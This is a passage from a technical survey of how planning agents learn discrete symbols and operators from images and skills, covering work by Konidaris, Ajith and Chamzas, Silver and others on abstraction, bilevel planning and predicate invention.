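Longer tasks were harder. In four simplified Atari games, planning with the learned tables gave a useful policy only in Freeway, where it scored 35 against the Q-network's 54. Biza and colleagues also averaged the Q-network's values within each cell and chose actions from the averages. This method scored 36 in Freeway and 21 in Space Invaders, where the Q-network scored 55. It did no better than random play in Asterix. In Breakout it beat the Q-network, 19 to 14, though the scores varied widely.

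Attali and colleagues use a loss based on the successor representation, which records how often the agent will visit each cell in the future, with later visits discounted. The loss uses neither rewards nor pictures. If φ(x) is the code for the cell containing state x, and ψ predicts future visits from that cell, training moves ψ(φ(x)) toward φ(x) + γψ(φ(x′)), where x′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. Q-learning similarly moves a value toward a reward plus the discounted next value. With four codes and random exploration, each room of the four-room grid became a cell. When they replaced the visit predictions with image reconstruction, the cells no longer reflected the agent's movements and were poor for planning.

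The cells also did not depend on an added irrelevant bit that changed at random on every visit. Lighting that stayed constant throughout an episode would be a harder test, because bright states would then lead only to bright states and the lighting would predict future visits perfectly. The useful cells sped up exploration in the four-room grid. With options for moving between cells, an agent first reached a randomly chosen goal after 1.5 episodes on average, compared with 5.4 and 8.7 for two other representation-learning methods and 30 for random exploration.

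A loss can also be designed to keep only the information that affects the choice of action. Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020), in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, train a network to group states together when good policies for several tasks act similarly in them, then run tabular Q-learning over the groups in a new task. In a navigation example, they trained on goals in three corners and tested on a goal in the fourth. Q-learning over such groups is known to risk settling on a suboptimal policy, but Asadi and colleagues did not observe this.

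*Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (Vuong, 2025) puts many of these choices into one framework, in which the loss measures how well a decoder can perform any chosen task using only the codes. For reinforcement learning, Vuong uses the two prediction tasks that Allen and colleagues designed for Markov abstractions. Predicting the action favors codes that record the key, which disappears from the floor when the robot picks it up, over codes that record the lighting, which no action changes.

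### From images to operators

Even good codes don't specify what actions do. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) first finds the states, then searches for facts and operators that account for the transitions between them. Each training example consists of an image, the number of the action that followed, and the resulting image. The numbers carry no information about objects, so picking up a mug from one place and picking it up from another are two different actions.

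An encoder with FSQ gives each image a code. The network learns to predict the next code from the present code and the action, and to predict the action from two consecutive codes. It never reconstructs the image. If two images share a code but the same action leads to different codes, another loss term pushes their encodings apart to refine the abstraction. Each code that occurs in the data becomes a node in a graph, and each recorded transition becomes an arrow labeled with the number of its action.

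A constraint solver then gives every node a list of true and false predicates and every action one operator. Each recorded action must be allowed where it happened, and its effects must turn the predicates of the starting node into those of the next node. These requirements alone are too weak, because an operator with no preconditions is allowed everywhere. The solver therefore treats an action as impossible at a node where the data contain no example of it, with a penalty for each exception. It looks for the solution with the fewest mismatched transitions, then the fewest exceptions, then the fewest effects, and finally the fewest preconditions. One of the operators it learned for stacking blocks was

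```
pick2
   requires:      b2, not b0
   makes true:    b0
   makes false:   b2
```

Ajith and Chamzas added the name "pick2" for readability, and b0 and b2 are predicates with no assigned meaning. Another network then learns to recognize the predicates in images. Given images of a start and a goal, a breadth-first search finds the shortest plan.

The tests used three identical blocks in simulation, a simulated dinner table with five objects and seven places to put them, and photographs of a real table with extra objects that never move.

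| Task | Actions | Recorded transitions | True states | Graph nodes | States after solving | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 18 | 5,000 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Simulated table | 70 | 12,000 | 101 | 101 | 101 | 35 |
| Photographed table | 64 | 3,000 | 71 | 111 | 71 | 35 |

For each distance between start and goal, Ajith and Chamzas tried 200 pairs of images and checked the plans against a graph of the true states. STRIPS-WM succeeded in every test with the blocks and the photographed table, but its success rate on the simulated table fell as plans grew longer. The four baselines were two searches that used the learned transition network without operators; LSR, which searches over clustered images; and a version of Latplan that received the action numbers. All four lost accuracy quickly on longer plans, although LSR solved the blocks task.

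Latplan's best run on the blocks task merged the 16 true states into 13. Its plans succeeded in 67 of 600 attempts, and giving the same 13 states to the constraint solver raised the number of successes to 113. The solver therefore helps even with poor codes, but it cannot restore distinctions the encoder has lost.

The success rates apply only to arrangements in the training data. If each place holds one object and the gripper can hold one more, five objects and seven places allow 6,720 arrangements, and the simulated data contain 101 of them. In a test with a simulated robot arm, the system could recover from a failed grasp by taking a new image and planning again if the objects ended up in one of those 101 arrangements. It could not recover when an object landed between two places.

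### How many codes to use

Vuong proves a bound on the data that finer cells need. The amount that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of codes, so doubling the codebook quadruples it. The experiments used noisy images of a ten-by-ten grid, codebooks of 50, 100 and 500 entries, and 3,000, 10,000 or 30,000 training samples. Discrete codes led to better navigation than continuous ones with the two smaller datasets, but worse navigation with the largest. With 10,000 samples, larger codebooks did better than smaller ones, so the predicted disadvantage of a large codebook did not appear at these sizes.

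Too few codes can make an exact abstraction of a task impossible. Biza and colleagues used 1,000 abstract states for tasks with three objects. The smallest exact abstraction for stacking has 936 states, but the one for building two stacks of two objects has more than 1,000, and their model succeeded at that task only 46% of the time even though it had trained on it. A few extra codes made training easier. In a small grid where only the agent's column mattered, the researchers used six codes for three columns, and the network divided the codes among the columns.

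Umili and colleagues needed at least 100 binary symbols to solve Lunar Lander, and learning was faster with 200 and 400. A hundred binary symbols could divide each of the eight numbers that describe the lander's state into more than 5,000 intervals. Their results show that an agent can plan with binary symbols, but these symbols may discard very little of the original state.

The placement of the codes matters as well as their number. On the simulated table, Ajith and Chamzas replaced FSQ with K-means, a standard clustering method, and gave the solver five minutes for each setting. With 60 or 80 clusters, the solver found no set of operators that fit. The best result came from 100 clusters, close to the true number of states, but at longer distances plans still failed more often than with FSQ.

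### Unused codes

In vector quantization, a codebook entry usually moves only when it is the nearest entry to some encoding. Entries that start far from the data may never move, leaving the network using only a few of its codes. A fixed grid has no entries to train, but it does not guarantee that observations will spread across its codes. The blocks task had only 16 states, so it was harmless that STRIPS-WM used just 16 of its 3,125 possible codes.

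In the extreme case, the network maps all observations to one code. Umili and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained without a decoder, so they also required the network to reconstruct the next state. To prevent collapse, Biza and colleagues rely on predicting action values, and STRIPS-WM relies on predicting actions. Attali and colleagues add a term that encourages equal use of all codes. This avoids collapse but also favors cells of similar size, even where a small region should have its own cell.

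### Codes that flip

A slight change in an image can change its code, because a value of 1.49 rounds to 1 and a value of 1.51 rounds to 2. Longer codes have more chances to change. If each of 200 bits independently had a 0.1% chance of flipping between two images of the same scene, at least one bit would flip in 18% of cases. A planner would then treat the two images as different states and might fail to recognize its goal.

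Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem. One of their remedies is to assume in advance that each bit has a 0.1 probability of being 1, instead of 0.5. Bits that the reconstruction doesn't need then tend to stay at 0 instead of varying at random. STRIPS-WM uses a loss term that pulls encodings toward the middle of their grid cell. For photographs, it also trains on altered copies of each image that should receive the same code.

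Even with these measures, some arrangements of the photographed table had several codes, so the graph had 111 nodes for 71 true states. A search over this graph succeeded in only 93.5% of attempts, because some arrows recorded from one node were missing from another node for the same arrangement. The constraint solver gave such nodes the same predicates, which raised success to 100%.

### Operators that do not compose

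For the simulated table, the solver found operators that reproduced every recorded transition, but some long plans still did not reach the goal. A plan can combine actions in ways the data does not cover, and one wrong step is enough to make it fail.

The effect was much worse when Ajith and Chamzas stopped treating unrecorded actions as impossible. The solver still matched every recorded transition, but used only two distinct predicate states, and no plan succeeded. Requiring at least 101 distinct states did not help much, because the operators still allowed 6,864 unrecorded combinations of node and action, compared with 9 in the normal system.

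But an unrecorded action may still be possible. In one example, the shortest path in the learned graph took 20 actions to rearrange the table, though a robot could have done it in four. The four-action route passed through an arrangement missing from the data, even though the robot had picked up and put down the same soup can in other arrangements. A person would write an operator for the can that ignored most of the other objects, but the learned predicates don't separate objects in this way. Picking up the banana from the seventh place changes ten predicates, while a handwritten operator might change three: where the banana is, whether the gripper holds it, and whether the gripper is empty.

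*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) describes a system that is given a set of concepts and rules for how actions change them. The network only has to recognize these concepts in the first image, and the system then plans entirely on imagined symbolic states. The trained encoder works with new layouts, rules and goals as long as the concepts stay the same. However, someone has to choose concepts that cover everything relevant to the task, and the system cannot use later images to correct a mistake in reading the first one.

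## Deriving symbols from the agent's skills

A designer who chooses concepts for a robot's planner relies mostly on intuition, but the robot's sensors and motors are very different from a person's. Konidaris and colleagues argue that the robot's skills determine which symbols it needs. Suppose a robot moves around a rectangular room. If its skills drive it to the middle of a wall, the planner needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If its skills instead take it along a wall to the next corner or door, the planner needs symbols such as "in the lower left corner", even though the room is the same.

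In this setting, the robot's skills and environment are fixed, but its goals may change. The robot can check whether a skill can start in its current state, but it does not know in advance the full set of states where that skill can start.

### Testing a two-step plan

Imagine a robot in a corridor ten meters long, whose state is just its position in meters. It has four skills:

| Skill | Can start at | Stops at |
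|---|---|---|
| Dock: return to the charger | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Approach: drive to the door | 0 to 10 | 8.0 to 8.6 |
| Align: creep to a mark beside the door | 7.5 to 9.0 | 8.1 to 8.2 |
| Ring: press the doorbell and back away | 7.8 to 8.4 | 7.0 to 7.2 |

Suppose the robot is somewhere between 7.6 and 8.8 and the plan is to run Align and then Ring. Align can start anywhere in that range and leaves the robot between 8.1 and 8.2. Ring can start anywhere between those two positions, so the plan is certain to finish. If the robot might instead be at 7.2, the plan could fail immediately, because Align cannot start there.

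To state the test in general, let Z be the set of states the robot might start in, and I_o the set of states where skill o can start. The image of a set X under o contains every state in which the skill might end:

Im(X, o) = { s′ : P(s′ | s, o) > 0 for some s in X }

A plan that runs o1 and then o2 is feasible, or certain to run to the end, exactly when

Z ⊆ I_o1 and Im(Z, o1) ⊆ I_o2.

For a longer plan, the planner computes the image after each skill and checks that it lies inside the next skill's start set. The planner treats the goal as a final skill that does nothing and can start only in goal states, so the same check confirms that the plan reaches the goal.

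Konidaris and colleagues' central theorem is that a planner can judge whether any plan is feasible, from any set of starting states, if it has a precondition symbol for each skill's start set and can compute images. The theorem covers fixed sequences of skills, but not plans that branch according to what the robot finds on the way.

### Whether these symbols are necessary

Konidaris and colleagues also argue that a planner needs precondition symbols and images. The test above succeeds exactly when a plan is feasible, so they reason that any other correct test must express the same conditions. But two tests can give the same result for every plan and still compute different things. They concede in their 2014 paper that this is possible in some environments. For instance, if every skill set bits showing which skills can run next, a planner could read only those bits. They reply that for any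 alternative test, an adversary could construct an environment where that test gives a wrong answer.

The reply shows that a method meant for every possible environment needs this information, though a particular task may need less. Dock and Approach can start anywhere in the corridor, so no plan fails at either of them, and a planner can safely leave out their precondition symbols.

### Subgoal skills and the plan graph

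Images can be arbitrarily hard to compute. If a skill sends each starting state to a different end state with no pattern, the only description is an infinite list. Many robot skills are simpler because they steer toward a target and correct errors along the way. For these skills, a planner may be able to replace all the images with a single effect set, Effect(o), which contains every state the skill can end in from any permitted start.

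Under the strong subgoal condition, the image Im(X, o) equals the effect set Effect(o) for every set X of permitted starts. The weak subgoal condition requires only that replacing the image with the effect set never changes the answer to a feasibility check. For every such X and every skill o′, Im(X, o) ⊆ I_o′ must hold exactly when Effect(o) ⊆ I_o′ does.

Suppose Approach stopped between 8.0 and 8.3 when the robot came from the left, and between 8.3 and 8.6 when it came from the right. The strong condition would fail, because the end state would depend on the start. The weak condition would fail too, because the robot could always ring the bell after coming from the left but not always after coming from the right. If Ring could start anywhere up to 8.7, the weak condition would hold, because the robot could always ring the bell, whichever side it came from. The simulated playroom has skills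 of this kind. The hand stops to the left or right of a button depending on where it came from, but it can press the button from both places.

With subgoal skills, a planner can work from a plan graph. Each skill is a node, and an arrow leads from o to o′ if Effect(o) ⊆ I_o′. For the four skills in the table, the arrows are

```
Dock      →  Dock, Approach
Approach  →  Dock, Approach, Align
Align     →  Dock, Approach, Align, Ring
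Ring      →  Dock, Approach
```

The graph has no arrow from Approach to Ring. Approach can leave the robot anywhere from 8.0 to 8.6, but Ring cannot start beyond 8.4, so the effect set only partly overlaps the start set. The planner has to use Align in between. Building the graph for n skills takes n² checks. The planner can then search it for a path without using positions.

If a skill meets neither condition, splitting it may help. In the version where the stopping place depends on the direction of travel, Approach can be split into "Approach from the left" and "Approach from the right". Approach from the left then has an arrow to Ring, because it stops between 8.0 and 8.3, which is inside Ring's start set.

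The graph can also guide skill design. Konidaris and colleagues recommend skills with large start sets and small effect sets, which roboticists compare to funnels. Align narrows a range of 1.5 meters to 0.1 meters, which is why it connects Approach to Ring.

### Skills that change only part of the state

The definitions so far assume that a skill controls the whole state. In a room full of objects, though, a skill usually changes only a few state variables, which are called its mask. In the playroom, moving the hand changes ten of the 33 variables, namely the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to each of five objects.

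To compute an image in this case, the planner first applies a projection, which drops every condition on the quantities in the mask. It then adds the conditions from the effect set:

Im(X, o) = Effect(o) ∩ Project(X, mask(o))

Suppose X contains the states where the hand is over the green button, the light is on and the music is off. For the skill that moves the hand to the ball, projection leaves "light on, music off", and the effect set adds "hand over the ball".

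The next step is to sort the features into factors. Two features belong to the same factor if exactly the same skills change them. The playroom has six factors. The distances from the eye, the hand and the marker form one factor each, and the brightness of the light, the music and the monkey's cry form the other three. Moving the eye also changes how bright the light appears, but the light switch changes the brightness without moving the eye, so brightness needs its own factor.

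Factors can keep the number of symbols small. If an effect set consists of a separate condition for each factor, each condition becomes one symbol. This doesn't work when the conditions are linked. For example, a skill might leave a robot either at the left of a table with its arm raised or at the right with its arm lowered. Separate symbols for place and arm would also allow two combinations that never occur. Linked factors need a symbol for each combination of factors that later skills might leave unchanged, and each additional factor doubles the number of combinations. The playroom had no linked factors, so 20 symbols were enough.

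A program can now write the PDDL operators. To find a skill's preconditions, it tries combinations of symbols, with no more than one per factor, and keeps those that describe only states inside the start set. For the effects, it makes the skill's own effect symbols true and makes false any old symbols that lie entirely within the mask. If the mask covers part of a symbol, the program replaces the symbol with its projection. The operator for pressing the green button is

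```
interact_greenbutton
   requires:      symbol1, symbol2, symbol3
   makes true:    symbol17
   makes false:   symbol18
```

The required symbols mean that the hand is over the button, the eye is over the button and the light is on. Symbol18 means silence, and symbol17 means that music is playing.

Konidaris and colleagues prove that if the skills meet the strong condition, with allowance for masks, the symbols that are true after a plan describe exactly the states the robot could be in. Under the weak condition, the symbols may also describe states the robot could not be in, but every feasibility check still gives the right answer.

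These guarantees depend on symbols that capture what the skills need. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) warns against equating a symbolic precondition with the set of states where a skill can start. A symbol for "the book is on the table" might be enough for one model of a task, but a grasping skill may also require that the gripper can reach the book.

In the playroom, writing the PDDL file took about half a second. The off-the-shelf planner FF then solved the task about a thousand times faster than a simple breadth-first search that worked directly with the sets. Some of this speedup came from FF's better search method, which visited 30 nodes instead of 667, but FF was also about 50 times faster per node. The plan is guaranteed to work for any arrangement of the objects, unlike a plan made from simulated samples. But this guarantee depends on handwritten sets, because the learned ones were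 too inexact to use.

### From sets to probabilities

*Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2015) traces the problems with learned sets to three assumptions: that learned boundaries are exact, that rare outcomes matter as much as common ones, and that a plan is acceptable only if it is certain to work. It addresses these problems by replacing sets with probabilities.

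A start set becomes a classifier that gives P(s ∈ I_o), the estimated probability that skill o can start in state s. In reality the skill either can or cannot start there, so the probability expresses uncertainty about states the robot hasn't tried. The set of states the robot might be in becomes a distribution, Z(s). The probability that the skill can start is then

∫ P(s ∈ I_o) Z(s) ds

and the image is the distribution over end states, given that the skill did start:

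Im(Z, o)(s′) = ∫ P(s′ | s, o) P(s ∈ I_o) Z(s) ds / ∫ P(s ∈ I_o) Z(s) ds

The planner moves the distribution over states forward one skill at a time and multiplies the probabilities that each skill can start to get the probability that the plan succeeds. It can also add up the expected rewards.

If Approach is equally likely to stop anywhere between 8.0 and 8.6, Ring can start with probability 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. The probabilistic test therefore gives the plan "Approach, Ring", which the set-based test rejected, this probability of success. Repeating both skills lowers it to 0.44, and putting Align before Ring raises it to 1. Small learning errors now change the estimate only slightly. If the robot learned 8.38 as Ring's upper limit instead of 8.4, the estimate would fall from 0.67 to 0.63. In the playroom, where the hand stops at a random point within 0.05 units of its target, learning a limit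 of 0.0459 would lower the estimated success probability by about 4 percentage points instead of ruling out the plan.

The strong and weak subgoal conditions also have probabilistic versions. The strong version requires a skill to produce the same distribution of end states from every start state. The weak version allows the distribution to vary with the start state, as long as the probability that each possible next skill can start stays the same.

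PPDDL, the probabilistic extension of PDDL, allows uncertain outcomes but not uncertain preconditions. Konidaris and colleagues therefore add a symbol called "notfailed", which every operator requires. Applying an operator makes this symbol false with the probability that the skill cannot start. In this model, a single failed start ends the plan, even if a real robot could try something else.

### A computer game and a mobile robot

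Konidaris and colleagues learned probabilistic symbols in two experiments. The table compares these with the hand-built playroom.

| | Playroom | Treasure Game | Mobile robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 33 | 9 | 30 |
| Skills | 20 | 9 | 10 |
| Skill executions for learning | none, sets written by hand | 4,000 | 167 |
| Skills after splitting | not reported | 39 | 12 |
| Longest planning time | 2.77 ms | 181 ms | 5 ms |

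In the Treasure Game, a character has to open doors with handles and a key, fetch a treasure and return to the start. The skills include climbing ladders, jumping and walking to the next obstacle. The shortest solution takes 42 skills, or about 3,800 basic moves.

The agent ran randomly chosen skills. To split each skill by its results, it grouped the executions by which variables had changed, then clustered the end states. If two clusters had overlapping start states, it merged them and treated the difference as chance. For example, jumping left from a central block lands on a ledge about 53% of the time and on the floor otherwise, so the agent treated this as one skill with two outcomes. This process produced seven factors, 30 symbols and 345 operators. Many operators described places the character could never reach, which makes the model longer but doesn't harm plans.

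The planning times do not show how often the plans succeed in the game. When writing the operators, the agent rounded any probability above 95% that a skill could start up to 100%. If every skill in a 42-step plan actually had a 95% chance of being able to start, the whole plan would succeed only about 12% of the time, but its probability in the model would be 100%.

The robot had two arms and a depth camera, and it had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. It could not open either container while holding the bottle. A bright light inside the cupboard prevented it from seeing the bottle there, and the open cupboard door blocked the light switch. The robot had to learn these rules from its sensor data, including compressed depth images, because the researchers had not programmed them into its skills.

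In one of two demonstrations, the robot began in front of the closed cooler, which held the bottle. It opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, then drove to the cupboard, switched off the light, and opened the door before going back for the bottle. Choosing this order requires looking several skills ahead. The learned symbols also left out redundant facts such as "the bottle is in the cupboard", which follows from the bottle being in neither the cooler nor the gripper.

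The number of executions was low largely because of preparation. People chose all 167 by hand to cover the task evenly, and printed tags marked the handles and the bottle so that the skills could locate them. A simple memory filled in whatever the camera could not see, since the method assumes that the state contains everything relevant. Some of the learned probabilities were also wrong. For example, the model gave only about a 69% chance of successfully switching off the light, but the failures it predicted all came from errors in learning and image compression. The model also captured a real failure, the cooler lid bouncing shut, which happened in one of 13 attempts. Konidaris and colleagues call the demonstration very limited, and two successful plans are too few to estimate how reliable the system is.

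### Skills whose outcome depends on the start

The method works best when a skill has a few distinct outcomes. A skill for going through the nearest door needs one part for each door, which is manageable in a small building. Splitting a skill takes much more data when several things vary together. If a robot picks up 20 kinds of objects in 10 rooms, and the program treats each combination separately, it has to learn 200 parts. The robot experiment used about 14 executions per part, and at that rate learning all 200 would take 2,800 executions.

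Some skills have no finite split. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024) study abstractions that predict the next ground state and which skills can start as well as the full state does. They prove that such an abstraction can be finite if and only if the skills meet the strong subgoal condition. The result makes sense only if each part of a split skill counts as a separate skill, because a skill that leads through one of two doors has an outcome that depends on the start state but needs only two abstract states. A skill that moves a ball a fixed distance has no finite split because every start position leads to a different end position.

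This limit applies to predicting the ground state exactly, which planning may not require. The twenty cells for the cart that reverses at each end of its track don't give its exact position, but they still predict every later cell correctly. A finite model may therefore be enough to determine which skills can run, even if it cannot reproduce the exact motion.

Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris learn a continuous abstract state instead of finite symbols. They tested the method on a simulated ball and a four-legged robot in a maze, with skills that moved each a fixed distance. The learned state for the four-legged robot kept the robot's position and body orientation and discarded most of the detail about its joints. An agent that planned with this model learned to reach goals in the maze faster than two strong model-based methods, DreamerV2 and DreamerV3. But a PDDL planner cannot search over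 a continuous state, and a person has no list of symbols to read.

In *Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions*, Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues (2025) keep the idea that an abstract state represents a distribution over ground states. They derive conditions under which the abstract process is Markov and approximately preserves the original model, and apply their method to a maze that the agent sees as images.

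### Symbols for more than one environment

A symbol that refers to map coordinates is useless in a building with a different layout. *Learning to Plan with Portable Symbols* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2018) defines symbols by what the agent senses around it. The view from in front of a door is much the same in any building, so the agent can reuse what it has learned about doors.

Symbols based on the agent's nearby view can confuse places that look alike. In *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (2019), James, Rosman and Konidaris describe a robot in a building whose corridors have identical dead ends. Its skill for moving inward always leads from a given dead end to the same junction, which has either a window or a wall. Because the robot can't see which dead end it is in, the learned operator gives each kind of junction a probability of 0.5.

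The solution is to number the regions of the current building where a skill behaves differently. The portable symbol dead-end becomes dead-end(X), where X is the region's number. The robot counts how often each skill takes it from one region to another. James and colleagues prove that the portable symbols and region numbers together are enough to calculate the success probability of any plan, if the robot can also recognize the goal in the current building.

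The agent has to relearn only the numbers and the links between them. In the Treasure Game, it needed about 1,600 samples per level at first, but only 900 after four levels and about 700 after seven. In a simpler task, where a rod slides along a track between blocks, the number fell from 600 to 330 after two layouts. The standard of accuracy was loose, however, because the agent stopped collecting samples once its model gave correct two-step plans an average probability above 0.75. If every pair of steps in a 42-step plan had a probability of 0.75, the probability of the whole plan would be only about 0.002.

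Region numbers also mean nothing to a person. *SkillWrapper* (2025) instead uses predicates that have a label in words as well as a classifier.

### Goals that the skills cannot express

A set-based planner can reach a goal only if some plan leads to a set of states that lies entirely inside the goal. In the playroom, pressing the green button starts the music at a random volume between 0.3 and 1.0. "Music on" is therefore a valid goal, but no plan can guarantee a volume above 0.8. A person would turn the music off and on again until it was loud enough, but a fixed sequence of skills has no step for checking the volume and deciding whether to try again.

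Probabilities help only partly. If all volumes are equally likely, the planner can report that a single press has a 29% chance of producing a volume above 0.8. But to keep pressing until it succeeds, the agent needs a plan with branches and a symbol for "louder than 0.8" that none of its skills would otherwise require.

A new skill that set the volume precisely would make the goal reachable and add its own symbols. The theorem does not determine which skills a robot should have. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025) works in the opposite direction, first learning symbols from demonstrations of a task and then using them to divide the task into skills.

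## Predicates about objects and planning at two levels

In the playroom, the operator for pressing the green button applies only to that button. A second green button would add new distances to the state, and the agent would have to derive new symbols and another operator for it. A household robot finds different objects in every room, so it needs symbols that also apply to objects it has never handled. Predicates such as On(x, y) can apply to new objects because their arguments can be any objects of the right type.

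### Why On(x, y) works for any number of blocks

A classifier tests whether a predicate holds, using the continuous features of the objects in the predicate's slots (Kumar, McClinton and colleagues, 2023, *Bilevel Planning for Robots*). For On(x, y), it might check that the bottom of x is within a centimeter of the top of y and that their centers nearly line up. A program computes the abstract state by running every classifier on every suitable combination of objects and keeping the facts that are true, such as On(b1, b2).

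Three blocks can stand in 13 different arrangements of towers, four blocks in 73, and ten blocks in almost 59 million. A model with a fixed set of cells needs one cell per arrangement, and none of the cells for three blocks describes a scene with four. The predicate On(x, y) needs only one classifier, which the program applies to 6 ordered pairs when there are three blocks and 90 when there are ten. Operators with slots for objects also carry over to scenes with different numbers of blocks, but the operators in STRIPS-WM have no slots.

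Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, trained several systems on tasks with four or five blocks and tested them on tasks with six or seven. The success rate fell from 99.2% to 81.6% for UniPred, their predicate-based system, and from 89.2% to 38.8% for a graph neural network that imitated the demonstrations. Both can handle any number of objects, so that ability alone does not explain the gap. UniPred works out a new symbolic plan for each task, which probably helps when the tasks get longer.

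Relations can also make a model independent of the size of the map. In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026), an agent learns logical rules for a grid game where it must get past lava. Its rule for dying uses the relation between the agent and an adjacent lava square it moves into, not coordinates, so the rules learned on a ten-by-ten grid also worked on a larger one without retraining. The agent first reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO needed 129. However, people had supplied the relation "adjacent" and the templates for the rules, so the agent had less to learn than PPO.

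### Symbols first, numbers second

A plan such as "pick up the book, put it on the shelf" leaves open how to grip the book and where on the shelf to put it. Bilevel planning searches for the symbolic plan and then for the missing numbers. In the version that Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) use in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, each operator comes with a skill that has open numerical parameters and with a sampler, a neural network that proposes values for them. The planner also has a simulator that predicts the exact result of every action. It works as follows:

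1. A classical planner finds a symbolic plan and lists the abstract state that should follow each step.
2. The sampler proposes numbers for the first step, the simulator predicts the result, and the classifiers compute the new abstract state. If it matches the list, the planner moves on to the next step. Otherwise it samples again.
3. After a fixed number of failures at one step, the planner goes back to the previous step and samples new numbers there.
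4. If it has to go back past the first step, it takes the next symbolic plan.

Suppose a robot has to add two books, each 12 cm wide, to a shelf with 30 cm of free space. If the sampler chooses the first book's position uniformly, a third of the possible positions leave less than 12 cm on both sides. The fact "book 1 is on the shelf" is true in all of them, so the problem appears only when every sample for the second book fails. The planner then chooses a new position for the first book. If the shelf has only 20 cm free, no pair of positions works. The planner eventually drops this symbolic plan and tries others, until it reaches one that first clears some space.

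A limited number of samples can miss a good position, so failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The failure also yields no information that the planner could express in symbols, so the classical planner produces the next plan on its list, which may fail for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues report that backtracking is often the slowest part of bilevel planning, and that designers put much of their work into predicates, operators and samplers that reduce it.

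Konidaris and colleagues aim to avoid this search by deriving symbols from skills, so that any plan valid in those symbols can run to the end. Silver and colleagues want planning to work without that guarantee, because learned abstractions usually lose important geometric detail. They require only that each operator work from at least one suitable state with at least one choice of numerical parameters. A wrong symbolic plan then wastes time, but the robot does not act on it.

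### Choosing predicates that speed up planning

Silver and colleagues start from the few predicates needed to state goals, such as On and OnTable for stacking blocks. These are too few for efficient planning. They cannot express that a robot must hold a block before stacking it, so the classical planner keeps producing plans that cannot work. Their program invents the missing predicates from 50 to 200 demonstrations. It takes candidates from a grammar, a set of rules for building tests out of the objects' features.

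Ideally, the program would choose the predicates that make planning fastest and most successful, but measuring this for even one set of predicates requires training the samplers and running the full planner. Silver and colleagues therefore estimate planning time without samplers. For each candidate set, they learn operators from the demonstrations, generate symbolic plans for the training tasks, and compare each plan with the demonstrated solution to estimate the probability that suitable numerical parameters exist for it. The score adds up the time spent on each plan, weighted by the probability that the search ends there, plus a large penalty for finding no solution.

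For example, suppose the penalty is 100 seconds and, without a predicate for holding, the planner tries three plans that each take a second and have a 10% chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, so the expected time is about 73 seconds. If the first plan with the predicate takes two seconds and has a 90% chance of working, the expected time is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 12 seconds, even though each symbolic search takes longer.

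The program adds predicates by hill climbing, repeatedly making the change that most improves the score. In the blocks task, it invented four predicates that correspond to "holding this block", "not holding this block", "hand empty" and "nothing on top". Across four simulated robot environments, predicates chosen by estimated planning time did much better than those chosen by prediction error or by a criterion based on bisimulation. One likely reason is that a bisimulation has to preserve every difference in behavior, including differences that only make the symbolic search larger.

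The grammar limits which predicates the program can invent, because someone has to choose features to build simple tests from. A camera image has no such features. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) replaces the grammar with neural classifiers. Its system, IVNTR, first trains a pool of classifiers and then selects among them by hill climbing on a planning score, which avoids training the networks on that score.

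### Pretrained models as a source of predicates

A pretrained language model can propose predicates such as "hand empty" before the robot has collected much data. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can also judge whether a predicate is true in a picture. Pix2Pred uses a vision-language model for both tasks. UniPred uses a language model only to propose predicates, and trains its own classifiers on demonstrations.

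Each predicate proposed in UniPred comes with a guess about whether each skill makes it true (+1), makes it false (−1) or leaves it unchanged (0). These guesses take the place of labels. If a skill has a nonzero effect t on a fact, the classifier's output should be (1 − t)/2 before the action and (1 + t)/2 after it. If the skill has no effect, the two outputs should be the same.

Suppose a robot picks up a toy, puts it down and picks up another. The correct guess for HandEmpty is −1 for picking and +1 for placing, which gives the values true, false, true, false over the four states. If the language model wrongly guesses 0 for placing, HandEmpty becomes false after the first pick and stays false after placing, but the second pick requires it to be true beforehand. No classifier can satisfy all these conditions, so the training loss stays high.

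With eight skills, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible guesses for a single predicate, and testing each one means training a network. IVNTR uses the loss to guide a systematic search through them. UniPred converts the loss into a score from 0 to 100 and returns that score to the language model, which revises its guess. Predicates with a low enough loss enter the pool for selection. For photographs, an object detector cuts out each object, and a pretrained vision network, DINOv3, turns the cutout into features for the classifiers. Twenty demonstrations were enough for each of two tasks with a real robot.

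In one of these tasks, the robot may wipe the table only when no toys are left on it, which is a fact about all the toys at once. Putting a toy in the box makes this fact true only if that toy was the last one on the table, so no operator can list it as a regular effect. UniPred lets operators change only basic facts such as OnTable(toy1), and works out "no toys on the table" from them after every step. In simulation, UniPred and IVNTR solved 93.4% and 91.6% of the table-cleaning test tasks with this addition, and none without it.

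Wang and colleagues also tested how often each system produced a workable plan from photographs of new scenes. In the retrieval task, the robot has to move obstacles aside to reach its targets.

| System | Table cleaning | Cluttered retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92% | 98% |
| IVNTR, with facts about all objects added | 90% | 96% |
| Pix2Pred, given the correct predicates and some correct labels | 73% | 87% |
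| Pix2Pred, given the correct predicates | 33% | 18% |
| Vision-language model planning directly, with handwritten constraints | 11% | 30% |

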